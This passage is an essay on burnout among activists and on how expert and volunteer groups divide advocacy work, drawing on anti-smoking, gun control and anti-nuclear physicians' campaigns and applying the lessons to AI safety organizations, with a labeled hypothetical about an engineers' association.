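According to Cox, a study of peace activists in the 1990s found that relationships with other activists were both the most common reward of the work and the most common source of stress. Maslach and Mary Gomes, who cited the study in their own work on activist burnout, add isolation as a cause, because activists have to keep thinking about a large danger that most people around them would rather ignore.

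In a 2015 study, Cher Chen and Paul Gorski interviewed 22 American social justice and human rights activists. In the abstract, reproduced on the cooperatives website GEO, they blame a "culture of martyrdom" for hastening burnout and making the activists less effective. George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016) reports that 77 percent of participants attributed illnesses to burnout, though it gives the number of participants as 30, not 22. In a second study, of 14 education activists, Gorski and Chen found that people felt guilty for resting or even for mentioning burnout. The Society Pages, a sociology website, notes that activists of color also met racism inside the movement, which wore them down faster. Maslach and Leiter quote an activist who described similar guilt, saying "you're never working hard enough."

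These interviews show how burnout feels, but they are poor evidence of how common it is because Chen and Gorski looked for people who had burned out. Downton and Wehr's *Persistent Pacifism* (1998) has the opposite problem because they chose 30 peace activists who had stayed. The activists said that fitting peace work into everyday life helped them, but people who quit may have tried the same thing. Other samples are smaller or unusual. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (2025) studied five people. In CANVAS's *Rest as Rebellion* (2025), more than 86 percent of 44 activists reported exhaustion, but over a third of them were living in exile. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans write in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2023) that there is almost no research on why people leave movements.

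### Volunteers who stayed and volunteers who left

*Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to interview both people who stayed in a movement and people who left. It draws on interviews in 2022 with 13 current and 13 former members of Extinction Rebellion in Sweden, whose volunteers block roads and accept arrest. The former members had stayed for an average of 1.4 years.

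Protesters who left and those who stayed both doubted that their protests were working. Many who left had joined to set off a mass mobilization, and they saw the crowds stop growing. Those who stayed had either settled for smaller results, such as making more people aware of the problem, or expected the big change to take decades. Some said they had a duty to act whatever the outcome.

This seems to conflict with another finding Simiti describes, that people who treat activism as their core purpose in life are the most likely to burn out. Both findings could be true if a sense of duty keeps people in a movement but also stops them from resting. The Swedish activists who avoided exhaustion had strong convictions and took breaks, because they expected to fight for the rest of their lives. Some who left had planned on a short, intense effort.

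Eklöf and colleagues heard that Extinction Rebellion's lack of formal leaders was both its appeal and its weakness. Some members would not accept the informal leaders who emerged, and newcomers couldn't find a role. When quarrels broke out, outside mediators came too late. One former member said that the organization had been designed to attract many people within six months and had no system for handling conflict over several years. Others wanted to do less but couldn't find anyone to take over their tasks. Some finally left when the pandemic stopped the meetings and they lost the company of other members.

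These accounts rely on memory, and people who have left may make their decision sound neater than it was. Former members had been away for about two years when they were interviewed.

### Whether pay makes a difference

If unpaid work were the main cause of burnout, paid staff should burn out much less. *Human Rights Movement*, from the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, describes an online survey of 346 human rights workers in which 19 percent reported burnout and another 19 percent appeared to have post-traumatic stress disorder. The burnout figure depends heavily on who chose to answer. The true share would be about 10 percent if burned-out workers were twice as likely as others to respond, and about 32 percent if they were half as likely because they were too tired.

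Public-health workers are a larger comparison group. Bryant-Genevier and colleagues (2021) surveyed 26,174 employees of American state, tribal, local and territorial health departments for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the pandemic. Fifty-three percent reported recent symptoms of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress, or suicidal thoughts. Nearly a quarter had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their work, and symptoms were more common among people who couldn't take time off. The survey did not measure burnout, and people with symptoms may have been more likely to respond. Still, being paid didn't protect these workers from the strain of an emergency that brought too much work and public anger.

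Pay probably affects how soon people leave after burning out. Volunteers can stop at any time without losing income or benefits, so those who burn out soon drop out. Employees who quit lose their income, and perhaps their visa or health insurance, so they may stay for a year while doing the job badly. Membership organizations should therefore look for burnout among people who have stopped coming, while research groups should look for it among current staff.

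### The strains of AI safety work

Nobody seems to have published a survey of burnout among AI safety professionals or volunteers in 2025 or 2026. PauseAI has not published how long its members stay. About a fifth of MATS alumni don't work in AI safety or security, but they may have burned out, failed to find a job or preferred something else. This section therefore relies on individual accounts and on research on people who work for other causes, which point to likely strains but don't show how many people in AI safety suffer from them.

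Short expected timelines are a feature of the subject and affect both researchers and campaigners. Swedish climate activists could justify a rest because their struggle would last for decades. Someone who expects AI to escape human control within three years can't use that argument, but she may still be wrong to overwork. Suppose, as a guess, that she could work either 70 hours a week for 18 months before burning out and stopping, or 45 hours a week indefinitely. The faster pace gives about 5,500 hours in total. The slower pace reaches that total after 28 months and gives about 7,000 hours over three years. The faster pace makes sense only if she is confident that the decisive period will be over in a little more than two years, and even then exhaustion may impair her judgment when it matters most.

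AI safety work offers few visible signs of progress, whereas climate campaigners can measure emissions. But working on AI safety has become less lonely. Maslach and Gomes wrote about people who know of a danger that society won't face, and by late 2026 a British prime minister was talking publicly about the danger from AI.

Repeated rejection happens mainly in the professional field, where many fellowships accept fewer than one applicant in twenty. Even an applicant with a 10 percent chance at each of eight programs would be rejected by all of them 43 percent of the time, if the decisions were independent. She might read too much into those rejections, which are weak evidence about her ability. In an online discussion of whether a 3.5 percent chance was worth taking, one applicant counted discouragement as a drawback of applying and preferred to look for better odds elsewhere. People who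 give up at this stage aren't counted among professionals who left, because they never became professionals.

People who get into the field may still have little job security. A researcher on a one-year grant, whose funder takes three months to decide on a renewal, has nine months to produce something worth renewing. Grants can also fall through. In November 2022, the staff of the FTX Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money, resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to pay many grants it had promised. Senior people have steadier jobs but tire from supervising too many juniors, because the field has too few mentors. That shortage also keeps others from entering the field.

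Volunteers avoid most of this because nobody selects them and no grant pays them, but they struggle to find time. A local leader of PauseAI US may give ten hours a week on top of a job or a degree, which adds up to 13 weeks of full-time work a year. Volunteer groups also admit almost anyone, so they will meet difficult people sooner than a fellowship will. In Sweden, members blamed conflicts with a few such people for driving others out.

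Both professionals and volunteers face hostile attention. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, wrote in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his door at dinnertime to serve him with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages about AI regulation and said it had good reason to ask who was funding Encode, which had sided with Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. Calvin was a lawyer with colleagues paid to help him, but a PauseAI volunteer whose employer asked about the firebombing of Sam Altman's home would probably have had to answer alone. Holly Elmore's quarrel with effective altruists suggests that hostility from allies can hurt as much as hostility from outsiders, as it did among the peace activists.

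### What helps

Activist groups have mostly left people to deal with burnout on their own. Cox describes a study of national organizations in the United States that celebrated successes together but treated burnout as each person's own problem. Driscoll (2020) likewise found that long-term environmental activists had to work out their own ways of coping.

Extinction Rebellion in Sweden tried to prevent burnout by starting meetings with a round in which people said how they felt and how much they had taken on. Current members told Eklöf and colleagues that this made it easier to refuse a task without shame. But the practice was not enough for everyone, since some members still left, and nobody compared groups that used it with groups that didn't.

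The best tests come from medicine. Panagioti and colleagues (2017) combined 19 controlled studies of attempts to reduce burnout among 1,550 doctors. The average reduction was small, at 0.29 standard deviations. Changes to the organization, such as its schedules and workloads, reduced burnout by 0.45, while programs that taught individual doctors to cope reduced it by 0.18. Doctors are paid staff whose managers can change their schedules, so the result applies most directly to research groups. It suggests that limiting how many fellows each mentor supervises would help these groups more than a course on resilience.

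The case for shared leadership in membership organizations is weaker, because it rests mainly on the link between teamwork and participation in Sierra Club groups. The Swedes were frustrated by having no leaders, which is different from sharing leadership. PauseAI's move to a small professional team concentrates leadership instead, though it should spare volunteers many late-night meetings. It could also weaken their loyalty. Simiti reports that people usually identify less with organizations they can't influence, though some bureaucratic groups keep their members committed.

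No study discussed here tested limited terms or paid organizers. A fixed one-year term would address two complaints from Sweden, the guilt of leaving and the lack of a successor, because everyone would know the departure date in advance. But groups would have to replace leaders often. If PauseAI had the 300 volunteer leaders it would need for its September sign-ups, and they stayed as long as the Swedish activists who left, it would have to find about 214 new ones a year, or 107 if they stayed twice as long. Paid organizers could take over the paperwork and look for successors, but membership groups have little money to hire them, and organizers would help only if volunteers still had meaningful decisions to make.

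AI safety organizations could test which of these measures work without spending much. PauseAI could offer one-year terms in half of its local groups, chosen at random, and count how many leaders from each half were still active in any role two years later. MATS already surveys its alumni and could add a few questions about exhaustion and why people left. Both organizations would have to keep surveying people who had left, since surveying only current members would miss those whose answers matter most.

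## How expert bodies and membership bodies can divide the work

Some exhaustion comes from asking the same people to do everything. A volunteer who runs a local group after work can't also keep up with research on AI models, and a researcher who spends her evenings at town meetings will probably do worse research. Campaigners on other issues have divided research and local organizing between separate groups. American anti-smoking campaigners divided the work especially well, though nobody planned the division.

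In *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, Nathanson (1999) compared the campaign against smoking with the one for gun control. Both began in the late 1960s and early 1970s and took on a popular product with rich defenders, but the campaign against smoking achieved far more.

### How Americans restricted smoking

Medical researchers established that smoking was harmful, publishing studies from 1950 that linked cigarettes to lung cancer. The American Cancer Society (ACS), a charity led by doctors and business people, ran one of the largest, which followed 187,766 men. It could do so partly because it had more than a million volunteers to do the fieldwork. In January 1964 a committee under the surgeon general, the government's leading spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The committee did no new research, but its report made scattered findings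 official.

Doctors' organizations then did little. The American Medical Association refused to endorse the report in 1965. The ACS's branches in tobacco-growing states feared losing donations, and the society decided to condemn cigarettes without attacking the companies that made them. It mostly kept to health education until the early 1980s. In 1965, Congress passed a law that required a mild warning on cigarette packs and barred states from requiring a stronger one. The law also required the surgeon general to report on smoking every year, which kept the danger in the news for decades.

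A staff-run group, Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), took up the legal work. John Banzhaf, a law professor, founded it in 1967 to bring tobacco cases before federal regulators. In 1979 it had eight employees and an income of about $366,000. It did not let its members campaign locally in its name.

Other people did the local work. Clara Gouin of Maryland had lost her father to lung cancer when he was 57. In early 1971 she invited friends from her neighborhood and church to her living room, where they started the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP). A program director at the local lung association gave them space, a duplicating machine and, most usefully, a mailing list. When people elsewhere wrote to GASP, Gouin sent their names on printed labels to the group nearest them. By 1974 GASP had 56 American chapters, at least 22 of them with informal ties to a lung association. Each chapter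 ran itself, and Gouin never spent more than $10,000 a year.

GASP's members first asked for smoke-free meeting rooms and doctors' offices, and later for laws. In California they narrowly lost statewide votes in 1978 and 1980 but won in towns such as Berkeley, where the tobacco companies had less influence. By 1993 more than 500 American communities restricted smoking, almost all of them since 1980. As early as 1978, a polling firm working for the tobacco industry called the nonsmokers' movement the greatest threat to the industry's survival.

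Nathanson thinks the respectable charities and the bolder local groups complemented each other. GASP relied on medical findings it could not have produced itself, and it could make demands that ACS officials thought too risky. The officials also became bolder after more members of Congress spoke out against smoking, and in 1988 one of them called tobacco companies "merchants of death" on national television.

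It is harder to show how much the members added. A town might ban smoking in restaurants because activists asked for it, or a growing interest in health might have produced both the activists and the ban. Kenneth Warner tried to separate these influences in a 1981 article in *Science*. After accounting for taxes and news coverage, he attributed part of the fall in smoking during the 1970s to a change in attitudes that the nonsmokers' movement brought about. This is reasonable evidence, since few other groups were campaigning at the time, but attitudes could have changed for other reasons.

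GASP also went further than the experts by calling nonsmokers "involuntary victims" in 1971, when researchers had little evidence that other people's smoke caused disease. The surgeon general didn't devote a full report to the subject until 1986. Nathanson argues that people need much less proof to reject a risk that others impose on them than to give up one they have chosen. GASP turned out to be right about the danger, but the patients who demanded bone marrow transplants without good evidence turned out to be wrong.

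The anti-smoking campaign worked best among people like its own members, who were mostly educated and well off. Richer counties in California adopted smoking rules earlier. In 1994, Americans who had not finished high school smoked about as much as the most educated had in 1966. The AFL-CIO opposed federal limits on smoking at work.

### Why gun control did worse

Gun control groups had no equivalent of the surgeon general's report on smoking. Criminologists, lawyers and doctors disagreed about whether guns themselves caused deaths, and even about who was qualified to say. In a 1993 poll, 42 percent of Americans thought a gun made a home safer, while few people had ever thought cigarettes did.

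The groups also gave each other little help. The two main national organizations began as partners in the 1970s but soon separated, and one favored stricter regulation than the other. Some activists Nathanson interviewed wouldn't share mailing lists or were uneasy about appearing on the same platform. A Maryland woman founded Missing Peace after a 12-year-old brought a gun to her son's school. Like GASP, the group was small, poor and run by volunteers, but it had no equivalent of the lung associations to support it. Its founder said she might quit if she couldn't raise more money soon.

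Their opponents, by contrast, had members. Tobacco companies set up smokers' rights groups that nobody took seriously, whereas the National Rifle Association (NRA) could call on a large and loyal following in almost any legislator's district. *Big Guns or Big Talk?* (2018) later found that the NRA influenced state laws on carrying concealed weapons, although public opinion and other factors mediated its effect.

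Gun control groups did better when they worked with a profession. Police organizations broke with the NRA in the mid-1980s over issues such as armor-piercing bullets. Activists gave the police much of the credit for the Brady Act of 1993, which introduced background checks on people who buy handguns from dealers. One activist told Nathanson that nobody had listened to "liberal preachers" until local police officers said they were worried too. But the NRA had also weakened itself by refusing to compromise.

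Since Nathanson finished most of her research in 1996, gun control groups have found more of the volunteers they lacked. A mother in Indiana started Moms Demand Action after the Sandy Hook school shooting in 2012, and it now has chapters in every state. In 2022 Congress passed its first major gun safety law in almost thirty years. Yet more than half the states now let people carry a concealed handgun without a permit. Having their own members has helped the campaigners, but not enough to overcome an organized opponent.

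AI safety resembles both campaigns in some ways. As with guns, experts disagree about the danger and many people like the product. But AI companies have money and customers rather than a mass membership, and they impose the risk on everyone else, so campaigners can use the argument that worked for GASP. GASP's local victories are the hardest part of its success to copy, because a town council can ban smoking in restaurants but has no practical way to control how a company trains a model. Local groups can campaign about data centers, and state groups about state laws, which is one reason the moratorium on those laws mattered so much. The 1965 cigarette law also restricted states, but only on labels and advertising, so campaigners could still ask for smoke-free places.

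### Doctors against nuclear weapons

A professional association combines features of both forms, since it can have tens of thousands of members but requires a credential to join. Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) began this way in Massachusetts in 1961. According to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Physicians for Social Responsibility Records*, PSR's founders saw preventing nuclear war as a new kind of preventive medicine and wanted to give doctors the scientific data on which political decisions partly depended.

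PSR published articles on the medical effects of nuclear war. Hodgkin (2025), in *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?*, credits PSR's advocacy with a role in President Kennedy's decision to sign the 1963 test ban. PSR's share of the credit is uncertain, because Hodgkin sits on its board and many other people were pressing for a ban at the time. PSR declined after 1969, when the Vietnam War had taken over public attention.

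Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician at Harvard, helped revive PSR in 1978, at first to oppose nuclear power. The National Library of Medicine's *Biography* says that PSR's membership rose sharply around the time of the Three Mile Island reactor accident. By 1985 PSR had more than 30,000 members and was the American branch of a federation, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW).

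Abrams (1994), in *Origins of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, tells the federation's early history from the diaries of James Muller, an American cardiologist who spoke Russian. By the end of 1985 the federation had 145,000 members in 41 national groups and had won the Nobel Peace Prize. Over 60,000 of those members belonged to the Soviet group, which makes the total less impressive. The Soviet group's leader, Yevgeny Chazov, was a senior official who had helped look after the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's health, and Soviet doctors were hardly free to start a rival group.

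The doctors probably helped a mass movement against nuclear weapons that was already forming, although Muller believed they had set it off. They were certainly early, but PSR held its first big symposium on nuclear war in February 1980, only two months before Forsberg's paper on the freeze appeared.

The doctors' medical credentials let them speak on a subject where few politicians could contradict them, but also limited what they could discuss. In December 1980 three American and three Soviet doctors met in Geneva to plan their first conference. Muller showed the Soviet doctors letters from two Americans who had refused to take part because they distrusted the Soviet government. A Soviet surgeon, Mikhail Kuzin, shouted at him and left the room. At dinner Muller pointed to the crack between their two tables and told Kuzin that they would lose everything if they strayed to either side of it.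 The doctors agreed to keep to medicine, and to criticize both superpowers or neither.

The agreement held the federation together but made it look evasive. News emerged in 1985 that Chazov had signed a 1973 letter denouncing Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet physicist and dissident. Leaders of ten European Christian Democratic parties asked the Nobel committee to reconsider the prize. The federation replied, truthfully, that it dealt only with nuclear war, but this did not help Sakharov, who was then in internal exile.

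The doctors also argued about who should speak for them and what they should say. In March 1980 Brezhnev answered an open letter from PSR, and Caldicott wanted to attack President Carter publicly for not answering it. Muller thought the attack would make PSR look like a Soviet pawn, and he refused to board a plane with her until she promised not to make it. She later fell out with Bernard Lown, the federation's American co-president, and stopped working with the federation. When the Nobel committee invited Lown and Chazov by name to accept the prize, some members resented the attention to two famous men.

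Caldicott also tried to divide the work. She wanted PSR to keep educating people while a separate group, the Women's Party for Survival, lobbied Congress, according to Synapse (2019), a newspaper at the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors who disliked politics could then stay in PSR, and women without a medical degree could join the other group.

British doctors widened their own group's aims instead. *'Treatment Not Trident'* (Laucht, 2018) describes the Medical Campaign Against Nuclear Weapons, which had about 3,500 members and admitted nurses and other health workers. It kept its distance from the much larger Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament to avoid losing doctors who thought medicine should stay out of politics. By late 1984 the public was losing interest in the medical effects of nuclear war, so the group's leaders began to campaign for the government to cancel its new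 Trident missiles and spend the money on health care and foreign aid.

The new campaign got the doctors into the newspapers, but it took them away from what they knew best and did not stop the government from buying Trident. Doctors know how many burn patients a hospital can treat, but they have no special knowledge of whether a government that canceled a missile would spend the savings on hospitals. Laucht also finds one of the group's comparisons misleading because it ranked countries by health spending without considering how well they spent it.

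In 2007 the international federation tried something closer to Caldicott's plan when it launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which grew to include hundreds of partner organizations. *Reducing the risks of nuclear war* recounts that medical organizations presented the health evidence in the negotiations that led to a treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017. The treaty soon had more than sixty member states, but none of them has nuclear weapons, so the campaign has had more effect on international law than on nuclear arsenals.

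### Five choices for a founder

The founders of all these groups had to decide who could join, who would make decisions, speak for the group and pay for it, and how closely it would work with allies. Each decision limited the others. The ACS raised money in tobacco states, so its officials avoided attacking tobacco companies. The doctors' federation wanted Soviet members, so its leaders couldn't defend Sakharov. GASP needed hardly any money, and its chapters could say what they liked.

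Founders can keep their group too far from its allies or too close to them. Gun control groups that wouldn't exchange mailing lists were too far apart. GASP was so close to its sponsor, the lung association, that in 1973 some of the association's leaders thought GASP was controlling it, and a report recommended separating the two. They kept the connection but made it more formal. The association lent GASP names, rooms and equipment, which were probably worth more to GASP than a shared name would have been.

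A donor can also connect expert and local groups. In the 1990s the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation backed the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a national organization that opposed the tobacco lobby. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gun Marches Won’t Matter Unless We Learn From Past Social Change Wins* describes how the foundation also paid for coalitions in 48 states to work with community groups. Sharing a donor makes cooperation easier, but if the donor loses interest, the national and local groups may run out of money at the same time.

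### Narrow groups and staff-run campaigns

Leicht prefers narrow groups to a popular movement. These groups would divide the work by constituency, each providing political support in the policy disputes where it has a stake. Few people would see them mainly as AI safety groups, so their mistakes would do less harm to the experts' reputation.

His example, Encode, has a narrow membership but a broad program that covers all kinds of AI risk, as Ben and Severin point out. It has campaigned for laws against deepfakes, which students have good reason to fear. But it also co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill to reduce the risk of catastrophes from the largest AI models, although students have no more at stake in preventing a catastrophe than their parents do. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

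Encode is therefore better evidence for narrow membership than for narrow demands. GASP similarly recruited people who hated the smell of smoke in their clothes, but it aimed to make smoking so unpopular that smokers would quit. These examples partly address the worry that artists or students who join over their own concerns will do nothing about extinction, since their leaders can add preventing it as a goal if the members agree.

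But a group that does this loses some of the protection Leicht wants. The more it campaigns on catastrophic risks, the more easily opponents can describe it as an AI safety group fronted by young people. OpenAI's demand for information about Encode's funding suggests that a narrow identity doesn't stop opponents from investigating who funds a group. If one foundation paid for ten such groups, officials would soon treat them as a single group. The groups might also compete, as gun control groups did, unless someone persuaded them to share their resources.

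Like ASH, ControlAI has staff who can change their message in an afternoon, but few people who can keep up the pressure in a particular legislator's district. ASH could leave that work to GASP, and ControlAI could do the same with PauseAI. When people use its letter templates, ControlAI could ask whether they would like to hear from a local group, and pass on the names of those who agree. This would cost almost no money. However, a legislator who met a rude PauseAI volunteer might trust ControlAI less if she knew it had referred the volunteer.

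### An association of AI engineers

AI researchers and engineers could also organize as PSR's doctors did. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a step in this direction, though it is known mainly for its conferences, the first of which was held in Paris in February 2025. An association of people who build AI would know the technology better than PSR's doctors knew missiles. But many AI engineers would be criticizing their own employers, whereas PSR's members did not work for missile makers.

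Imagine that some American engineers start an association called Engineers for AI Oversight, and that an open group, Citizens for AI Oversight, starts soon afterward. (Both groups and all their numbers are invented.)

The engineers first decide to admit only people who have spent at least a year building, testing or studying AI models. AI engineers have no license to look up, so someone has to check each applicant's job history or published work. If 10,000 people apply and each check takes 15 minutes, the checks take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. If half of the applicants qualify, the association also turns away 5,000 people who wanted to help. Clara Gouin would have been one of them. The association can send them to the open group, but some will feel insulted and join nothing.

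The 5,000 members then need a way to make decisions. Suppose 2,000 of them work for large AI companies and vote together. If everyone votes, the company employees have 40 percent of the vote, so they can't pass a proposal alone, but they can block any that needs a two-thirds majority. If only 900 of the other 3,000 members vote, the employees have 69 percent and can pass any proposal.

Excluding the employees would solve this problem, but the association would lose the people who know the newest models and have the most influence over the companies. The founders instead reserve most board seats for members who work elsewhere, and require both the board and a majority of voting members to approve any new position. This makes the association slow to take new positions. A vote with four weeks' notice would have been useless when Blackburn and Cruz's deal over the moratorium fell apart within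 two days. The board can respond that quickly only on matters the members have already settled.

The board trains ten members to speak publicly, each only about his or her own subject. An engineer who tests models may tell a senator why a test failed, but not whether China would keep to a treaty. This rule protects the association's credibility, as keeping to medicine protected the doctors', but reporters who want an opinion on China will call someone else. The speakers change every two years so that nobody becomes as closely identified with the association as Lown was with the doctors' federation, which leaves the public without a familiar face.

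Dues of $120 a year bring in $600,000, enough for four employees if each costs $150,000. A donor offers another $1.4 million a year, which would pay for nine more. The donor would then supply 70 percent of the budget, and the association would have to dismiss most of its staff if he stopped giving. If the founders protect their independence by taking no more than a tenth of their budget from any one source, they can accept only about $67,000 of his offer. The money they turn down would have paid for nearly nine employees.

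Finally, the engineers and the open group have separate boards and bank accounts and share no employees. Their invented names, Engineers for AI Oversight and Citizens for AI Oversight, are a mistake because reporters will confuse them, as they confuse PauseAI with PauseAI US. The open group should choose another name, even though it will recruit more slowly without the engineers' prestige. Separate offices and accounts might cost $60,000 a year, a tenth of the engineers' dues.

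The groups still need to help each other. The engineers offer to check the open group's leaflets for technical errors, and the open group finds constituents to join the engineers at meetings with legislators. Checking the leaflets carries some risk for the engineers, because any error they miss will embarrass them too. If they refuse, their reputation is safer, but the open group will probably make more mistakes.

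Suppose a state legislature then considers a bill that would require outside tests of AI models before release. The engineers explain to the committee which tests are possible, and the open group's members visit the committee's undecided legislators in their districts. The next day the open group holds a rally for a complete pause. A legislator asks the engineers whether they want that too. They can tell her that their members voted for testing and took no position on a pause, but she may suspect that they privately agree with the crowd.
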